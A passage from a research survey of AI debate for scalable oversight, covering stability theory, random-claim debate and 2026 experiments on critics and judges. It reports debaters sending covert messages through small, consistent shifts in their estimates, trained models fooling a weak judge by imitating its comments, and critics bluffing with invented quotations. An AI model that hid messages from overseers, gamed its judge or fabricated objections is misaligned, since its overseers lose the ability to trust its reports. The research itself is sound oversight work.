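A dishonest Bob can use the same move against a true conclusion. Suppose all ten of Alice's smaller claims are true and her conclusion depends on all of them. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates fit his view that the conclusion is false, so Alice can't accuse him of inconsistency. She can show only that his estimate for one claim is ten percentage points too low. If she divides that claim into ten and he spreads his doubt evenly across the parts, his estimate for each part is only one point too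 low.

The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires a stable argument. Take the correct answers to the smaller claims, and suppose that each has at most a chance ε of being changed. The argument is stable with parameter ρ (the Greek letter rho) if the conclusion then has at most a chance

ρ × ε

of changing, even if the errors tend to occur together. A low ρ means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

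For example, suppose Alice claims that more than half of 90 studies support a drug, and 60 really do. Her conclusion fails only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong. If a random 15 are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 4. In the argument with ten necessary steps, one random error gives each step only a 10% chance of being wrong but always makes the conclusion fail, so ρ is 10. To cast doubt on the drug, Bob would have to be off by an average of 25 percentage points on the 60 studies, which is much easier to expose than an average of 10 points on the ten steps.

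If Alice can find a stable way to divide each claim and answer all the smaller claims correctly, she is guaranteed a positive average score whatever Bob does. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so catching Bob late makes up for earlier losses. If she answers wrongly, Bob can hold down her average score whether or not her argument is stable, and he needs only moderately more computing power than she has.

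The guarantee against a dishonest Alice has several limits:

- It applies on average over many questions, so the score in one debate doesn't settle who was right.
- Bob has to adapt to Alice's strategy. The proof shows that a good strategy for him exists, but its method of building one needs the correct answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way.
- The bound on Bob's work is multiplied by about 8 for every extra claim in a round. That makes a factor of 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Alice therefore couldn't present all 90 drug studies at once.

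The stability condition rules out correct arguments that depend on many precise steps, including most long proofs. The honest debater's primality proof is one of these, so both arguments about RSA-2048 could fail. The researchers accept this because the procedure can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest using Lean to check mathematical claims and reserving debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

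An earlier version of the work defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The revision corrects the definition.

### Choosing a claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler procedure that handles the same kind of argument. Alice again divides her claim into smaller ones, but she also has to say whether each is true or false, and her answers must together imply the original claim. Bob then calculates ρ from the structure of the argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend it in the next round. After the last round, a person checks the remaining claim.

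Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion and that a majority is enough. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Even without knowing which ones, Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking a false claim at random. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob may have only a 2% chance of picking it.

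The table shows what happens if Alice then defends the chosen claim with a second argument of the same kind. It assumes she has as few false claims as possible.

| Alice's argument in each round | Chance of picking a false claim | Chance of reaching a false claim after two rounds | Debates needed for a 95% chance of catching her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 26% | 6.6% | 44 |
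| 50 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 2% | 0.04% | About 7,500 |
| 99 steps, all of them necessary | 1% | 0.01% | About 29,400 |

The second level has 99 × 99 claims, so checking them all would take 9,801 checks. Random debates save a lot of work on the first argument, but for the argument with 99 necessary steps, checking everything would be quicker. This is why Bob may reject such arguments outright.

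In general, if Alice's answer is wrong, she loses with a probability of at least

1/ρᵈ

where *d* is the number of rounds. This holds for every individual question, whatever her strategy, and Bob doesn't have to adapt to her. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer all the smaller claims and keep ρ within the limit.

Dividing an argument more finely doesn't avoid the limit. Each halving of a 1,024-step proof has a ρ of 2, but after ten halvings ρᵈ is 1,024. If one step is faulty, Bob has about a 0.1% chance of reaching it, the same as if he picked a step at random.

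Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do much better if the debaters and judge can learn about human judgment only by asking for or predicting individual answers. Even if an honest Bob helps the judge, the two together need a number of answers roughly proportional to ρᵈ. This makes more precise a suspicion Barnes and colleagues had after the physics debates, that they could trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw. Within this framework, that is close to the best possible. *How to Avoid Debate*, which Li and colleagues mention, relies on a similar kind of robustness to check some computations with a single model and no opponent.

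### A correct verdict can still mislead

All of these guarantees concern the answer to the debated question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, object that a debater can win honestly and still influence the judge's other beliefs. In their example, a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe could choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame, although nobody asked about the cause and the opponent has no reason to dispute it.

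They demonstrate this mathematically for the version of doubly-efficient debate that uses probabilities. The judge has to tolerate small errors in a debater's estimates, because even an honest debater can't be exact. A dishonest one can make every estimate slightly too high to convey one message, or slightly too low to convey another. When *K* is 1, a shift of just under 0.04 percentage points barely affects who wins. But the message becomes clearer as the debate goes on, because the information it carries grows at least in proportion to

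Δ² × *T*

until it levels off, where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of steps. For a shift of that size, Δ² × *T* reaches 1 after about 6 million steps.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over many recent steps. Random errors mostly cancel out in the average while a consistent shift remains, so averaging over 10,000 steps can expose a shift 100 times smaller than the judge could detect in one step. This requires more work from the judge and addresses only the kind of message that Holland and colleagues studied.

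Critics have the same freedom in doubly-efficient debate, where a critic wins by naming any wrong step. If a proof contains both a slip in notation and a fatal gap, the critic could report only the slip. The judge would correctly reject the proof but might believe it needed only a small repair.

### Does anyone end up stating the flaw?

Doubly-efficient debate comes closest to producing a stated flaw. The critic has to name a step and the judge confirms that it is wrong, which gives at least a location and often a witness. However, it works because it excludes the arguments that are hardest to search. It helps a critic who could find the error by reading everything, but not one who suspects an error in an argument too long to write out.

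In prover-estimator debate, Bob can do well without anyone finding the flaw. If he suspects that one of ten claims is false without knowing which, he can report that accurately, but the judge still won't know where the flaw is. The benefit comes through training, because Alice should learn to give true answers if false ones earn her less on average. Someone deciding whether to accept a particular proof still gets Bob's judgment, as probabilities, but no reason for it.

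In the procedure that Li and colleagues propose, whenever Bob's random choices lead to a false claim, the judge ends up with a witness, a specific claim that she has checked and found to be false. She can follow the chain of claims back to see what it supported, even though Bob never had to understand the mistake. But when Bob rejects an argument because ρ is too high, he shows only that it is too fragile for this kind of check. Alice then has to find a sturdier argument, though the original may have no flaw.

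## Do extra rounds help in experiments?

In theory, several rounds let a debater who only suspects a flaw narrow it down until the judge can check it. Most experiments score only the judge's verdict. A few have also varied the number of rounds, and in most of those, most or all of the benefit came from the first objection.

### What the judge could see in the early experiments

The early experiments used questions about long passages of text. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one- and two-turn debates between people in 2022, and neither length significantly improved judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled people helped, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't. Khan and colleagues got good results with models in 2024.

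In the 2023 and 2024 studies, the judge couldn't read the passage, so a debater could help just by quoting the right sentence. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. In another 2024 study, also led by Zachary Kenton, weak judges saw complete problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller.

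A debater who has the text can help a judge who can't see it by supplying evidence, without finding any subtle flaw, but a judge who already has the whole proof needs someone to find the faulty step.

### When one objection was enough

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal let the judge see the problem and the full answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out from a few examples how one grid turns into another. A program can check the answers to both.

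One model proposes an answer. Another copy of the model, the critic, studies the answer and gives an opening statement that agrees or disagrees with it. Both then write two speeches at the same time as each other, so they can respond to each other only in the second. Neither may change its position, but both can win if the critic agrees with a correct answer. A weaker model then judges the answer. In consultancy, there is no critic.

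The researchers scored the judges by **macro-F1**. For each type of verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and averaged the two. This prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting everything. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 75%. Its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

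The table shows how many macro-F1 points (one point is 0.01) debate gained over consultancy, and how many verdicts stayed the same when the judge read the speeches as well as the opening statement. The text below explains the last column.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Verdicts the speeches left unchanged | Correct verdicts the judge had checked, in consultancy and in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
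| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 96% | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 99% | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 94% | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 94% | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 87% | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. When the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had simpler instructions, it did better in consultancy and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points.

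Debate improved on consultancy mostly because the judge rejected more wrong answers. In the larger Qwen pairing, for example, the judge wrongly accepted 16.0% of all answers after consultancy and 8.7% after debate. Elasky and colleagues consider wrongly accepting an answer a more important error than wrongly rejecting one, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

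The speeches after the opening statement added almost nothing. In the three pairings that benefited, they changed the judge's error rate by less than one percentage point, and in the larger Qwen pairing they raised it. With the Gemini models, a full debate cost about 49 cents per puzzle, compared with about 13 cents for a debate with only the opening statement.

The weakest judge, in the smaller Qwen pairing, was easy to sway. The speeches changed 13% of its verdicts, moving 104 from rejection to acceptance and only 28 the other way, but the error rate stayed about the same.

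### Two conditions for a benefit

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairings by two conditions. One is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's own verdicts had a macro-F1 of about 0.86, based on its published error rates. The judge scored 0.66 alone and 0.85, close to the critic's score, after reading the critic's opening. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better than its judge, so those judges had little to gain.

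The size of this advantage also depends on the judge. When a model as strong as the debaters replaced the larger Qwen pairing's judge, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The new judge scored much higher than the old one when there was no critic, and about the same when there was one.

The other condition is that the judge checks what the critic says. Claude Opus reviewed samples of the judges' verdicts and recorded whether each judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. The last column of the table gives the results for correct verdicts. In the three pairings that benefited, the judges nearly always checked. The gpt-oss judge checked far less often once a critic was present, and tended to restate the debaters' claims.

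The reviewer also labeled 30% to 75% of the smaller Qwen judge's correct rejections "lucky", depending on the procedure, meaning the judge had rejected a wrong answer without doing the work that would justify the rejection. No person checked these labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In both pairings that didn't benefit, the critic had no real advantage and the judge also checked less, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered more.

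### What a useful objection contains

Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for objections that a judge can test. For a grid puzzle, such an objection could be that a feature of the answer conflicts with the examples. One of their transcripts shows what a testable objection looks like and how debate rules can keep a critic from making it.

The programming problem is to find a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, where *n* and *s* are given. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. With three points, the tree is either a star, with sizes 3, 1 and 1, or a chain, with sizes 3, 2 and 1, so *s* can only be 5 or 6. But the proposer's program accepts any *s* from *n* up to the maximum. Given *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, it answers "Yes" and prints a star, whose sizes add up to 5.

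That objection is complete because it includes the input, what the program does and why the result is wrong. The judge can confirm it by adding three numbers. It also includes the cause of the error, which is that the program uses *n* as the smallest possible sum instead of 2*n* − 1.

The critic in this debate never made the objection. In its opening it tested *n* = 2 and *s* = 2, which exposes the same flaw, but it wrongly expected the answer "Yes" and approved the program. While preparing its first speech, it worked out that two points always give a sum of 3, found the correct minimum and considered admitting the bug. But its instructions were to keep defending its position, so it argued that the program was correct.

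The critic's reasoning had leaked into its speech. The judge then used the same minimum, constructed the case with three points and rejected the program. The researchers' summary attributes the objection to the critic, but in the full transcript the critic sides with the proposer throughout. The critic had a witness and an explanation of the flaw, but a second round didn't help because it wasn't allowed to change sides.

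In another transcript, the critic had found only part of an objection. The proposer's answer to a grid puzzle contained two copies of the input, in the top left and bottom right corners. The critic noticed the second copy and saw that a similar example had no such copy. But it couldn't work out what that corner should contain, so it dropped the point and agreed with the answer. In later speeches, it dismissed the objection as speculative. The judge returned to the objection, found that the input appeared only once in each of the five examples, and rejected the answer, which had 165 wrong cells out of 400.

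This critic had found a suspicious area and could have asked the proposer to justify it, but it treated an objection as worthless without a correction.

A more specific objection can also be false. In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly said that a program was wrong, but in its last speech it claimed that the program gave the wrong output for the input 0. In their summary, the researchers fault the judge for dismissing this claim, but the program in the full transcript handles 0 separately and correctly. The real flaw was elsewhere, and the judge accepted the program.

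### Letting the models change sides

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a procedure in which the models may change their answers. Two models first answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning and tries to identify the **crux**, the premise or step that causes the disagreement. They can continue for up to five turns but stop as soon as they agree.

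To identify cruxes, each model follows a prompt to list every concrete conflict between the two arguments, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it has to say which side has the stronger argument and why. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other one, rewrites its reasoning and states its confidence. Nobody checks whether the listed conflicts cause the models' disagreement.

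The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly at first. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over three sets of questions and both judges. The last row shows the score from always taking the first answer of the model that was right more often.

| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
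|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Standard debate, five rounds | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two consultants who never interact | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Models that may change sides | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better model's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Judges were right 62.1% of the time when the models could change sides and 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, where the models had to defend their first answers. Standard debate did about as well as a coin toss between the two answers, so part of the 12.9-point difference reflects how badly it worked here. When the models could change sides, judges were 13 points more accurate than with two consultants who never interacted for one pair of models, but about 3 points less accurate for the other pair.

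The last row isn't a practical alternative, because nobody would know in advance which model to trust. But it shows that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 together did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 alone. To check that the results didn't depend on one model being stronger, Jiang and colleagues also selected questions so that each model was right about half the time. On these questions, the new procedure averaged about 59% and debate about 42%.

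### When both models agree on a wrong answer

The models ended in agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the models agreed on the right answer. Judging by the published scores, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on a wrong answer about 40% of the time, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking between 28% and 32% of the time.

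In every discussion, one model started with the correct answer. Whenever the models agreed on a wrong answer, that model had given up the correct one after reading a case for a wrong one.

The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting their wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues treated "high" confidence as a 75% chance of being right and measured the average squared error. A model that was always wrong and highly confident would score 0.75², or about 0.56. When the models moved to a wrong answer or stayed with one, their scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.55. Each model therefore claimed high confidence in at least half of those cases, and GLM-4.6 did so in nearly all of them.

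Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are cooperative, meaning that they follow instructions and reason reliably. They say a dishonest model would undermine debate in a similar way, but in a debate, another model has to keep arguing against the dishonest one. If the models may change sides, a dishonest model only has to convince its partner, and then the judge hears no opposing argument.

When the researchers instructed models to be more or less agreeable on one set of 126 questions, the number of right answers stayed between 84 and 86. This suggests that the procedure isn't very sensitive to how agreeable a model is, but the experiment didn't test a model that is trying to mislead.

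The benefit was also limited to weak judges. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, changing sides beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by about 3 points for stronger ones. A strong judge may learn more from two opposing arguments than from hearing that the models agree.

### Adding more rounds

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares debate lengths more directly. In this study, models debate before a judge that evaluates chatbot safety. The study measures agreement by κ (kappa), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The score was 0.57 with no debate, 0.70 after one round, 0.71 after two and 0.73 after three, then fell slightly with four and five. Most of the gain therefore came from the first round.

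More rounds can also do harm. *MADRAG* (2026), which describes a system for scoring essays, reports that a second exchange sharply reduced the accuracy of the judge's scores, possibly because longer debates wander and introduce contradictions that the judge has to sort out.

These studies measured judges' decisions about finished answers. Kenton and colleagues instead studied models trained through debate, using mathematics problems and a judge weaker than the model in training. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, for example by imitating the judge's comments. The judge stayed accurate for much longer when a critic took part.

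They also tested a third turn, in which the model that wrote the answer replies to the critique. In preliminary experiments with their usual judge, this did not help. They then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, a critique helped, and adding a reply helped more. Training with the weakened judge and the extra turn produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the usual judge and only a critique.

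This is the clearest evidence that an extra round can help, but the critic spoke only once, so it had no chance to refine its objection. With the weakened judge, it had learned to bluff, often by inventing quotations or claiming that the other model had misread the problem. The reply may have helped by exposing false objections, which would make the verdict more accurate without either model stating a real flaw more precisely.

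The researchers also limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, because without a limit the critic won almost every time by writing at length. They acknowledge that this makes subtle errors harder to explain.

### Why the results differ

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic did most of its work before the debate began, tracing programs or comparing grids, and then put its findings in the opening statement. If it had found a real flaw and described it well, the judge could check the objection without further speeches.

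Extra rounds could have helped most when the critic found no flaw at first. This happened often. Going by the published error rates, critics approved between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers, depending on the pairing. But once a critic had agreed with an answer, the rules required it to keep that position. The finding that later speeches added little therefore applies to debates where a critic can't report a flaw it finds late.

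Allowing models to change sides removes this obstacle, but a model may then change its answer because the other model sounds convincing, not because it has found a flaw. If the critic in the tree problem had changed its verdict and reported the case with two points, the judge could have checked that case. But when a model adopts its partner's wrong answer, the judge loses the only objection she had.

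What the judge can see and check also matters. The judges in the reading experiments didn't have the text, so more quotations could give them new information. The better judges of programs and grids could test an objection themselves. The judges of expert science questions could read everything but knew too little to settle the dispute, and they nearly always accepted whatever the models agreed on.

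The size of debate's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. In some earlier studies, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend the answer it had produced, so the gains they found are harder to attribute to a weak comparison, although the judge's instructions still affected those gains.

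The three 2026 experiments show that additional speeches often add little to a good first objection. Unlike the human physics debates, none of them used recursion, so they don't test whether dividing an argument repeatedly can help a critic that starts with only a suspicion.

### Is the flaw clearer after the last round?

None of these studies measured whether the critic specified the flaw better after later rounds than after the first. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's verdicts and reviewed how the judge reached them. Jiang and colleagues collected lists of conflicts but did not compare them with known errors. Kenton and colleagues described the critiques their models learned to write, but scored the final answers and the judge's accuracy.

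An example from Jiang and colleagues shows what such scores can miss. The puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and to identify an intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the correct solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7. GPT-4o chose a different intermediate result and relied on 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7.

In the second round of a standard debate, Claude Sonnet 4 objected that GPT-4o had not given a complete solution. GPT-4o then relied more openly on its faulty sum, and in the fourth round Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out that the sum used only three numbers. Pressing GPT-4o for details had turned a general complaint into one that anyone could check.

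When the models could change sides, they first swapped answers and then swapped back. Claude Sonnet 4 named the missing 7 in the third turn, and GPT-4o accepted the correct solution. When the same models argued without interacting, neither mentioned the missing number. The judge chose the right answer under all three procedures, so they got the same score, though the models stated the flaw only in the two interactive ones.

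One puzzle can't show how often this happens. A direct test would need arguments with known flaws, such as those in *FindTheFlaws*. Researchers could compare the critic's first and last objections with the expert's annotation and count the false objections at each stage. They could also run a critic alone for as long as the debate takes, to find out whether any improvement comes from the opponent's replies or just from more time.

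Scoring only the final answer would not be enough, because a solution can reach the right number through an unjustified step, as Elasky and colleagues found in trial debates on mathematics. A judge of the final answer has to rule against a critic that objects to such a step, even though the critic is right about the reasoning. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal propose grading mathematics against a list of specific requirements instead. They also want to find out whether critics trained through debate learn to make objections that are easier to test, which would show whether later rounds become more useful with training.
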